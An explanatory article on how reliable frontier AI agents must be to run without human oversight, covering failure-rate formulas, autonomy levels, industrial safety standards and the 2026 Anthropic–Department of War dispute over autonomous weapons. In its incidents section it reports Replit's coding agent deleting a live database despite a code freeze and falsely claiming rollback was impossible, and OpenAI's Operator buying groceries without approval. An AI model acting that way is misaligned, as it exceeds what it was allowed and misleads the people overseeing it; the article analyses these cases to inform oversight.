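# Reliability requirements for running frontier AI models without human oversight

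## What reliability and autonomous operation mean

A reliability requirement for an AI model is the highest failure rate acceptable in a given use. These requirements have become pressing because models now edit software, place orders and send messages as well as answer questions, and companies increasingly let them take these actions without a person approving each step. Some people argue that today's most capable models fail too often to run this way, or that nobody can yet show that they fail rarely enough. This argument is best known from the 2026 dispute over autonomous weapons between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of War, but it also applies to an agent that pays refunds or audits medical records.

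### Models, agents and repeated runs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, which produce text one small piece, or token, at a time. An agent is a model that can also act through tools, for example by running code or issuing a refund. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a model, a set of tools and a set of instructions, which software runs in a loop. The model reads the request and picks a tool, the tool returns a result, and the model uses that result to pick the next step, until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit such as a maximum number of turns. A simple chatbot is not an agent by this definition, because its model does not control the course of the work. The guide gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because it involves judgment and exceptions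 that fixed rules handle badly.

The same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so two identical runs should produce the same output.

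AI agents often behave differently when given the same task again. In the Princeton University study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero on every model that allowed it, ran each task five times, and still found that agents able to solve a task often failed on a repeat. Part of the cause is that computers round decimal numbers, so a long sum comes out slightly different when the order of adding changes. That order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling and on how the chip schedules its work. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. The effect can grow in an agent, because one different word may lead it to use a different tool, read a different result and take different steps afterwards. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate this inconsistency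 with an airline agent that gets the same refund request five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times.

Inputs also vary in real use. Customers phrase the same request in different ways, and a database may return its fields in a new order after an update. A buyer can therefore learn very little from one successful demonstration about how the model will handle the next thousand requests.

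### The position of the human

A human in the loop approves each action before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system work and can stop it. Autonomous operation means that the human is out of the loop, so actions take effect without anyone approving them or watching closely enough to intervene. The distinction matters for reliability because a reviewer has a chance to catch a bad action before it does harm.

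One product can put its user both in the loop and on the loop. Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, used a web browser by reading screenshots and moving a cursor. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company trained the model to ask for confirmation before completing a purchase or sending an email, which put the user in the loop. On certain sensitive sites, such as email services, Operator put the user on the loop by running in a "watch mode" that paused the work whenever the user went idle or left the page.

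The trend in coding tools is away from approving each action individually. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a report on Anthropic's usage research, describes experienced users who stop approving every step but interrupt more often when something looks wrong. Anthropic later announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated classifier would take over approvals for most of its individual and team subscribers. The classifier allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the tool goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Every action the classifier allows is autonomous unless the user happens to be watching. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

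Autonomy is thus a matter of degree, and engineers have long treated it that way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, each named after the role left to the user. The table applies these levels to an agent that handles refunds.

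| Level and user's role | What the refund agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Looks up orders and drafts replies on command | Directs every step and decides every refund |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the casework | Edits the agent's work and can take over at any point |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the case from start to finish | Answers the agent's questions about policy and preference |
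| 4. Approver | Issues refunds up to $500 | Approves refunds above $500 |
| 5. Observer | Issues all refunds | Reads the activity log and holds an off switch |

The $500 limit at level 4 comes from Rabanser and colleagues, whose hypothetical airline forbids its agent to pay out more than that without a supervisor. A rule like this, which determines which of a system's actions or results a person reviews, is an oversight policy. Under this policy, the same agent has a supervisor in the loop for a $600 refund but not for a $60 one. At level 5, a manager is on the loop if they follow the log live and can immediately switch the agent off, but not if they read the log the next morning.

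Autonomy therefore depends on how a company sets up an agent for particular actions, and the same model can operate at any of the five levels. OpenAI suggests in its guide that developers decide how much autonomy to allow for each tool by rating its risk as low, medium or high. The rating would depend on whether the tool can change data or only read it, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake.

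Writers disagree about whether full autonomy exists yet. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Feng and colleagues, however, place two research systems at level 5, Voyager, which plays the game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which runs experiments and drafts papers. The disagreement matters little for reliability, because even an agent that pays only small refunds unsupervised needs an acceptable failure rate on them.

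### What a claim of reliability has to contain

Reliability is the probability that a system meets a stated specification, under a stated operational profile, over a stated period or number of tasks. The specification is the written account of which behaviour counts as success and which as failure. The operational profile is the mix of tasks and conditions the system will meet in real use. This definition of reliability follows the classical one in software engineering, which Rabanser and colleagues give as the probability of working without failure for a specified period under specified conditions.

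Suppose a company advertises its refund agent as "99% reliable" and adds nothing else. Nobody could test the claim, because it leaves out details that a test would need.

An agent's measured failure rate depends on what its specification covers. Rabanser and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that makes a booking change correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller turns out to be the account holder, and no harm follows. The call is a success if the specification covers only the final booking, but a failure if it includes the identity check, and a worrying one, since an impostor could use the same gap. Two testers applying these different specifications to the same recordings would arrive at different failure rates without either making a mistake.

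The operational profile matters just as much. Imagine that the agent mishandles 0.5% of routine requests and 20% of disputed ones. If 95% of requests are routine, the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 1.5%. Then a storm grounds the airline's flights and half of the requests are disputes. The rate becomes 0.5 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.20, or about 10%, with no change to the agent at all. In general, if a share qᵢ of the tasks is of type i, and the agent fails on a fraction pᵢ of that type, its failure rate is

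p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₖpₖ

where k is the number of types. A tester who does not know the shares cannot compute p, however carefully they have measured each type.

That leaves the period. If failures are independent of one another, the probability of getting through n tasks without any failure is

R(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at about 1.5%, the agent is 98.5% reliable over a single request. Over a day of 200 requests, it will fail about three times on average and has only about a 5% chance of no failures. Both percentages describe the same agent, so an advertiser can make it look more reliable by quoting the 98.5% figure without saying that it covers a single request.

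This definition cannot yet be fully applied to most agents. Rabanser and colleagues argue that its parts are ill-defined for agents built on language models. An agent may reach a correct result by an unsafe route, it may encounter web pages and instructions that no designer listed in advance, and the software and data around it keep changing. They propose their own metrics for use until the field agrees on something more formal. The difficulty varies with the agent's use. A refund desk has a written policy and a record of past requests, so its managers can draft a specification and estimate a profile. The maker of an agent that may go anywhere on the web has much less to work from, and will probably have to limit any reliability claim to a particular use before anyone can check it.

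The word also has a broader meaning in ordinary speech. *New Paper*, a plain-language summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, points out that people call a coworker reliable partly because that coworker admits to being unsure and tends to make mistakes that others can fix. The narrower definition can cover some of this. For example, a specification can count a confident wrong answer as a failure. How much harm a failure does is a separate quantity, called its severity.

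Capability, as distinct from reliability, is what a model can do on at least some attempts under favourable conditions. The airline agent that approves a valid refund three times in five is capable of approving it.

A system is trustworthy if a person is justified in depending on it, including when nobody can check its behaviour. Rabanser and colleagues avoid the term because much writing on AI also uses it to cover fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy.

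### Two incidents

Rabanser and colleagues open their paper with failures by agents that had looked capable in their makers' assessments. Two of these failures show how the terms apply.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent's replies also wrongly stated that a rollback could not restore the data, which Lemkin later recovered by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the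 agent can only plan.

In the other case, which cost much less, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator in early 2025 to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". In his column, republished by the NZ Herald, Fowler recounts logging the agent in to grocery services that held his saved credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to the delivery service Instacart. Fowler walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, a phone alert showed that Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, or $31.43 with delivery, fees and a tip. Fowler had asked only for a search and had not approved a purchase. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

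Both agents were capable of doing what the user wanted. One only had to leave a database alone, and Operator had already found cheaper eggs and normally asked before buying anything. Both users had reason to think they were in the loop, but that depended on the agent stopping to ask. When it didn't, they were out of the loop without knowing it. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, which is part of the specification, so it defined what counted as failure but did not prevent it. The separate databases Masad promised would put a barrier in the agent's way whether or not it followed instructions.

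OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks involving risky actions and found that it asked for confirmation, on average, in 92% of the cases that needed it. In a separate trial without safeguards, the model made 13 errors on 100 prompts like those OpenAI expected from users. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

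The tests cannot establish whether those figures are good enough, which depends on three further questions. The first is what failure rate is acceptable for a given use, since an 8% chance of a missed confirmation may be tolerable when the worst outcome is overpriced groceries but intolerable when it is a lost database. The second is what evidence would show that an agent meets that rate, since a result from 607 test tasks may not carry over to real customers' errands. The third is who should make these judgments, since OpenAI and Replit chose their own safeguards, and Fowler and Lemkin found out afterwards where those safeguards failed.

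## The argument that current models are not reliable enough

People who want to keep humans in charge of frontier models often rely on an argument with three premises. It applies to one use of a model at a time:

1. Mistakes in this use are so grave that the model's failure rate must be below some level, r.
2. Nothing shows that the model's failure rate in this use is below r.
3. When a failure rate must be below r and nothing shows that it is, a person should keep overseeing the model until something does.

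The model therefore should not yet operate autonomously in this use. A stronger version of the argument replaces the second premise with the claim that the evidence shows a failure rate above r. The objection is then to a fault in the model, rather than to a gap in what people know, as in the weaker version.

Suppose an airline will accept at most one wrong refund in 1,000 from its refund agent, and tests the agent on 100 past requests. If the agent makes five mistakes, the strong version applies. Provided that failures are independent, an agent that met the requirement would make that many mistakes or more in fewer than one in ten million such tests. If the agent makes no mistakes, the weak version still applies, as it does to an untested agent. An agent that fails one time in 50, which is twenty times too often, has about a 13% chance of handling all 100 requests correctly (0.98¹⁰⁰).

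A long enough test could answer the weak version of the argument without any change to the model. Answering the strong version requires a better model, or a change to the task that makes mistakes rarer or less harmful.

The third premise puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the oversight. The usual reason is that removing oversight that was needed can do more harm than keeping oversight that wasn't. An organisation that keeps a needless reviewer wastes time and wages, and can correct the error whenever it likes. An army that removes a reviewer it needed may kill the wrong people. This reason is weaker when the stakes are lower. For example, a shop could sensibly find out whether an agent writes good product descriptions by letting it publish some. The burden must also be possible to meet. Unless the people who demand proof say beforehand what r is and which test would count,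 they can respond to every good result by asking for another.

### How Anthropic made the argument

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Department of War always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform, and the Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

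Between December 2025 and March 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. According to the District Court's summary, Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. On 15 January Amodei explained the company's proposed guardrails in detail. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations. He also offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier.

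Michael found the guardrails "just not workable", according to emails quoted in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also told Amodei that the Department does not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons. On 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses".

Two days later Amodei published the best-known version of the argument, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He defines fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. He accepts that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but says that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He adds that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on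 research to make the systems more reliable, and that the Department had not accepted. His second reason is that without proper oversight these weapons cannot match the judgment of trained troops, and that the guardrails they need do not yet exist.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that bars a supplier from sensitive military systems. Anthropic sued on 9 March. The District Court ruled for the company in August, but in September a court sided 2–1 with the Pentagon, as Antipov reported in *Пентагон победил Anthropic в суде из-за ограничений на автономное оружие* (2026).

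### Which version the evidence supports

Amodei's claim that current models are "not reliable enough" is the strong version of the argument because it is about the models themselves, not a lack of tests. Checking it would require the highest acceptable failure rate and the models' actual failure rate. Amodei gives neither figure in the statement.

The company's lawyers were less consistent. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) states that the company "has never tested Claude for those uses" and lacks confidence that Claude would work reliably or safely in lethal autonomous warfare. Those admissions support only the weak version. Yet the complaint opens with Anthropic's judgment that Claude "cannot safely or reliably be used" for such warfare. In a later paragraph, Anthropic concedes that it has neither trained nor tested Claude for the purpose but asserts that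 Claude is "simply not capable" of doing it responsibly without human oversight, a claim that a lack of tests cannot establish by itself.

In the complaint, Anthropic points to the random sampling that makes a model's answers vary between runs, and adds that models can state falsehoods confidently. *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* (Shah, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said that AI systems behave unpredictably in novel situations, and that in a weapon this could lead to "friendly fire, mission failure or unintended escalation".

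The District Court writes that Amodei's view of what was safe was based on Claude's "training and testing". That seems to contradict the complaint, but both can be true if the company tested Claude's general behaviour and drew conclusions about weapons from the results.

Such an inference can be reasonable, though some of the evidence for it is better than the rest. Random sampling shows only that the failure rate is above zero, which is also true of a refund agent for an airline that can tolerate a few mistakes. Trouble with unfamiliar situations matters more, since war produces many of them and an enemy will create them on purpose. If the acceptable rate of lethal mistakes is very low, a model that makes visible mistakes in easier work probably exceeds it. The strong version was therefore plausible for the models of February 2026, but Anthropic asserted it without publishing a failure rate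 for the use in question. The weak version has much firmer support, because Anthropic knew Claude best and said it had not run the tests. That version is enough to justify keeping a person in the loop.

Anthropic's motives do not settle whether current models are reliable enough. A supplier that calls its own product unfit for a customer's purpose is usually credible, and Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million at stake. But the company's reputation rests partly on caution, and Michael accused it, in the memo that justified the supply chain designation, of using the negotiations for public relations.

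Some employees of Anthropic's competitors reached the same judgment. On the day Anthropic sued, a group of Google and OpenAI staff filed an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to the case. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* counts 37 signatories, including engineers, researchers and scientists. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was among them and that they signed in a personal capacity. According to an AFP report in African Insider, they argued that current models are not reliable enough to be trusted with lethal targeting decisions, which is again the strong version of the argument. They asked for guardrails, either technical safeguards or restrictions on use, and so left the remedy more open than Anthropic did. Google and OpenAI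 employees backed Anthropic in court again in June, according to Briseño's *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (2026).

The brief shows that others shared Anthropic's judgment. Its signatories know how frontier models fail, and they had no obvious commercial reason to help a rival. Not all of their employers acted on the same view, however. Nolan writes that OpenAI made a deal with the Department within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks, and seemingly accepted the terms that Anthropic had refused. The brief also offers only expert opinion about failure rates. Its thirty-seven signatories draw on the same general experience of language models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than thirty-seven separate tests of a weapon would be.

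### The Department's position

The Department's public case was about authority, and its officials did not argue that Claude was reliable enough to select and attack targets alone. Anthropic's head of policy said that at the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and said that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised them and who would never hold a veto over it. The Department did not dispute this account. According to a person familiar with the talks cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Michael had argued that the government, not individual technology firms, should have the final say in how the military uses AI. Hegseth had already made this policy in a memorandum on 9 January, which required "any lawful use" wording in every Department contract to buy AI services.

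The Department also denied any interest in the use Anthropic was refusing, which Shah reports its spokesman Sean Parnell described as developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The source close to Anthropic said the company was making a judgment about product safety, not accusing the Department of planning such weapons. Both sides may therefore have agreed that Claude should not run a weapon unsupervised in 2026, but they disagreed about whether a supplier could write that into a contract.

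An official could accept all three premises and still side with the Department, because the premises don't specify who sets r, who judges the evidence or who decides when oversight can end. The Department also had some means of judging for itself. The District Court found that the Department and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They give the model prompts that imitate real applications and compare its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

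However, a weapon can be lawful and still work badly, so a promise to stay within the law does not address a supplier's belief that its product will fail. Amodei accepts in the statement that the Department makes military decisions and may choose its contractors. He claims only that Anthropic may decline to sell a product for uses in which the company believes it would endanger soldiers and civilians.

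Whether Anthropic wanted more than this is in dispute. Michael declared in the litigation that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. That would have involved the company in live operations, which the reliability argument does not require. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction beyond its usage policy. It also found that the policy was purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the Department used the model.

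### Whether generative models suit the task at all

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, thinks Anthropic concedes too much in its argument. In Khlaaf's view, language models and other generative systems are the wrong kind of technology for choosing targets, however closely people supervise them. They fabricate outputs because they are probabilistic, and they perform poorly on tasks unlike their training data, which are the kind that arise in the confusion of war. Khlaaf adds that these models fall far short of the reliability long required of defence and safety-critical systems.

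Khlaaf also criticises the distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support, where a model recommends a target and a person approves it. People tend to accept what a machine recommends (automation bias), so the person's approval may be a weak safeguard. Khlaaf concludes that if Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons, it is too unreliable for decision support as well. Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, also objected to where Anthropic had drawn its limits. Its *Statement* (2026) announced that four organisations had filed a brief alleging that Claude was already helping the Department to commit war crimes in Iran through uses that were not fully autonomous.

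Khlaaf's two points challenge different parts of the argument. Automation bias bears on the third premise, that human oversight is the safe choice until better evidence arrives. If reviewers approve nearly everything, a reviewed system fails almost as often as an unreviewed one, so their approval does not make it acceptable for a use that needs a failure rate below r. If reviewers catch most mistakes, decision support can be acceptable where autonomy is not. Khlaaf's conclusion therefore depends on how many errors reviewers catch in practice, which can differ greatly between an analyst with an hour to check a recommendation and an officer with ten seconds.

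The point about the technology concerns the word "yet" in the argument's conclusion, because waiting for a better model may be futile if generative models will always fabricate. But a system that sometimes fabricates could still do so less often than the acceptable rate, r, since any realistic r is above zero. To rule the technology out permanently, Khlaaf would need to make a much stronger claim than Anthropic's and show that targeting errors will stay above r however much the models improve and whatever checks engineers build around them.

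### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly object that an untested model is not necessarily unreliable. Anthropic's admission that it never tested Claude for warfare does not show that Claude would fail at it. But the weak version of the argument does not depend on the model failing. To rebut it, a defender of autonomy has to challenge the burden of proof, for example by showing that mistakes in a particular use do little harm and are easy to reverse. This can work for small refunds, but it is hard to see how it could work for lethal force.

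A developer that forbids a use may also prevent the tests that would justify allowing it. Anthropic banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, did not test Claude for it, and then cited the lack of tests to defend the ban. If nobody else could run the tests, Anthropic could keep the argument's second premise true indefinitely by not running them.

The reply to this objection is that a weapon can be tested without using it in combat. Engineers can run a model on simulated battles or recorded sensor data without letting its decisions control anything, and the Department already evaluates Claude without Anthropic's help. Amodei's offer of joint research to improve the systems' reliability also counts against the suspicion that Anthropic wanted to avoid finding out whether they were reliable. The objection still has some force, because a developer that asks others to wait for proof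 should be able to say what would count as proof, and Amodei's statement does not give a failure rate or trial that would lead Anthropic to lift the restriction.

Another objection is that the first premise counts only the harm done by the model's mistakes and leaves out the harm done by waiting. Michael raised this in early December 2025, as Albergotti reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (2026). He asked Amodei to suppose that hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them. He then asked whether the company would refuse to help because of its rule on autonomous weapons, and Amodei's answer outraged him.

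As the example shows, the argument leaves out the failure rate of oversight itself, which a fair choice of r has to take into account. Suppose officers who must approve every interception would be too slow to stop 30 missiles in 100, while an unsupervised system would miss only 10. Requiring approval would then let 20 more missiles through. The comparison must also cover different kinds of failure, because an unsupervised system that stops more missiles might also shoot down an airliner.

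Michael's question assumes that current models could stop the missiles, so it does not show that they would do better than the officers. Tests would have to establish whether the models could stop missiles dependably. The question works better as an argument for setting a separate requirement for each use. A system that fires only at incoming missiles has a narrow task and little time for human approval, whereas a drone that hunts for people in a city has a far more varied task and may leave time for a person to decide. Anthropic seems to have accepted some distinction of this kind by late February. According to an NBC News report that Anthropic cites in its complaint, the company said then that the military could use its systems for missile defence. But Michael refused to separate defensive from offensive weapons, and the Department demanded every lawful use at once, which made that distinction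 hard to pursue.

Finally, the argument may stop holding as models improve. Amodei wrote about "today", and Anthropic's lawyers qualified their claims with "currently" and "at least at present". When they filed the complaint, the newest Claude models were Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both from February 2026, and by April Anthropic had announced another, Mythos. Evidence that the February models failed too often would not prove that a later model does too, so the strong version of the argument needs new evidence for each new model. The weak version lasts longer because, although a new model may well be more reliable than the old one, nobody has shown that its failure rate is below r until someone tests it in the use in question.

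This makes the limit on weapons different in kind from the limit on surveillance. Amodei argues that mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values" and that the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible. Better performance would not answer that objection and might strengthen it, since a system that compiled records of every citizen's movements and contacts without error would be a more effective tool of control.

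Anthropic did not always keep the two limits separate. It says in its complaint that Claude cannot "safely or reliably" be used for either purpose, and the District Court quotes it as saying that giving up its usage limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A sceptic could therefore suspect that Anthropic is using reliability to hide a moral objection to the weapons themselves. One way to find out would be to ask whether Anthropic would lift the restriction for a model that passed a test both sides had agreed on in advance. Amodei's remark that autonomous weapons may prove critical and the offer of joint research suggest that it might. But Amodei also asks for guardrails and something like a soldier's judgment, so a low failure rate alone might not be enough.

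## How low the failure rate must be

Amodei's claim that current models are not reliable enough depends on r, the highest acceptable failure rate, for which he gave no figure. An organisation that can count its losses can work out r from the loss it will tolerate in a period, the number of actions the system takes in that period, and the average loss from each failure:

tolerable failure rate = tolerable loss per period / (actions per period × loss per failure)

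The part in brackets is what the organisation would lose if every action failed.

### Working out a requirement

Suppose an airline's refund agent takes 10,000 actions a day, each failure costs $50, and the airline will tolerate losing up to $1,000 a day. The agent can then fail at most 20 times a day, which is 0.2% of its actions.

Suppose another agent adjusts valves at a chemical plant, also 10,000 times a day, and a failure would release toxic gas. The owners will tolerate one such catastrophe in ten years. The agent takes about 36.5 million actions in that time, so its failure rate must be no higher than about one in 36.5 million. That is about 73,000 times stricter than the airline's requirement, although both agents take the same number of actions.

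"One in ten years" is an average, so if failures are independent, an agent that only just meets the requirement has a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe within the decade. Owners who want a 90% chance of avoiding any catastrophe in that time need a failure rate of about 2.9 in a billion, roughly a tenth of the rate that just meets the requirement.

The requirement also tightens as an agent does more work. If the airline's refund volume doubles and its tolerable loss stays at $1,000, the acceptable rate falls to 0.1%. An agent reliable enough for a small trial may therefore not be reliable enough for the whole business. Because the rate is per action, an agent whose tasks take many actions will fail on a larger share of its tasks.

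An average loss per failure can hide rare disasters. Suppose one refund failure in 10,000 exposes customer records and costs the airline $500,000. This doubles the average loss to about $100 and halves the acceptable rate to 0.1%. At that rate, the expensive failure happens about once in 1,000 days, so a manager who watched the daily totals for a year would probably not see one. Safety engineers avoid this problem by assessing the probability and severity of failures separately, as Rabanser and colleagues describe. The airline could do the same by setting one limit for wrong payments and a much lower one for exposed records.

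Somebody has to choose the tolerable loss, because the formula cannot determine it. An airline might accept losing $1,000 a day because the agent saves it more than that in wages. But when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer bears the loss and may not think the airline's savings justify it.

### Targets in aviation and industrial safety

Some industries set tolerable failure rates long before language models existed. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 333 years to fly a billion hours.

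Factories and process plants often use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It grades a safety function, such as a valve that shuts when pressure gets too high, by one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level sets a range for dangerous failures per demand (each occasion when the function has to act) for functions needed at most once a year, and a range for dangerous failures per hour for functions needed more often or all the time. The table gives the ranges from a guide to the standard by the software company itemis. A manual from the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs gives the same figures for failures per demand.

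| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as a failure probability below 1 in 100,000, without saying whether this is per demand or per hour. SIL 4 actually allows up to 1 in 10,000 per demand, or 1 in 100 million per hour.

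Engineers choose a safety integrity level (SIL) by working out how much a safety function has to reduce a risk, as Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* explains. Suppose the pressure in a tank would become dangerous once every ten years, and the owners will tolerate one explosion every 20,000 years. The tank's safety valve may then fail at most 1 in 2,000 of the times it is needed, which corresponds to SIL 3.

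The same reasoning can relax the requirement on an AI agent. If an independent valve stopped all but 1 in 2,000 of the chemical plant agent's dangerous mistakes, the agent could make one such mistake in about 18,000 actions, instead of one in 36.5 million, and still cause only one catastrophe in ten years. But the valve would then have to operate about every other day, so it would need a rating for frequent use.

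The hourly scale also shows that a rate per action can mislead. One catastrophe in ten years is one in about 88,000 hours, which is too frequent even for SIL 1. This corresponds to only 2.7 failures in 100 million actions because the agent acts more than 400 times an hour. To match the aviation target, it could fail only about 2.4 times in a trillion actions. If 20 copies of the agent shared the work, each copy's hourly rate would fall within SIL 2, but the plant would have as many accidents as before. A requirement therefore has to state its unit and whether it covers one copy or the whole service.

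In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Rabanser and four colleagues advised a US standards body that autonomous operation in critical infrastructure, or where public safety is at risk, will likely need 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. They added that no agent came close in March 2026. At 99.999% reliability, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day fails about once every ten days. That rate would be excellent for processing refunds but disastrous for running a chemical plant if each failure released gas. Their more general advice, that the threshold should depend on the use, is therefore sounder than any single fixed threshold.

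A company cannot simply give a language model a SIL because, as itemis explains, the figures apply to random hardware failures, such as a worn-out part. The standard classes faults in software or in a specification as systematic. A probability does not describe these faults well, so the standard controls them through rules for the development process. Aviation requires flight-critical software to behave deterministically, which language model agents often do not. Testing alone could not easily establish a failure rate either, since confirming the chemical plant agent's rate would take more than 100 million trials. Companies can still adopt these industries' practice of starting with the harm and working back to the required failure rate.

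### What US policy requires of autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the directive does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on weapons, points out that neither version clarifies the quoted phrase. A commander could arguably meet the requirement by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets.

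Under the testing rules, testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures, and must look for behaviour nobody anticipated. The tests should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and will stop or ask the operator if it cannot. After the weapon enters service, the military must monitor it and retest it when its software changes.

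Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need. Some defensive systems are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that protect bases and crewed ships from incoming missiles. Emil Michael told Amodei that the Department does not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons, but the Department uses that distinction in its own directive to determine which weapons need senior review.

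None of these rules includes a failure rate. The directive requires designers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Reviewers must also check that the testing standard suits the possible consequences of an unintended attack. Officials must therefore weigh severity, as in the formula, but the directive does not specify how much harm is tolerable. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Michael held that post while negotiating with Anthropic.

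The directive reasonably sets no single maximum failure rate, since a missile interceptor and a drone that hunts for people need different limits. But unless the Department publishes a threshold for each weapon, outsiders cannot check whether a weapon meets it, and officials can loosen it without changing the directive. Two people could follow the directive faithfully and still disagree about whether Claude is reliable enough for a weapon, so the directive cannot settle the dispute between Anthropic and the Department. It does support Anthropic's view that a weapon needs realistic testing first.

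Military projects may also not always follow the Pentagon's guidance on AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This suggests that some projects may not collect the data needed to measure their failure rates. It does not show that anyone broke the directive, because the survey was small, some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons.

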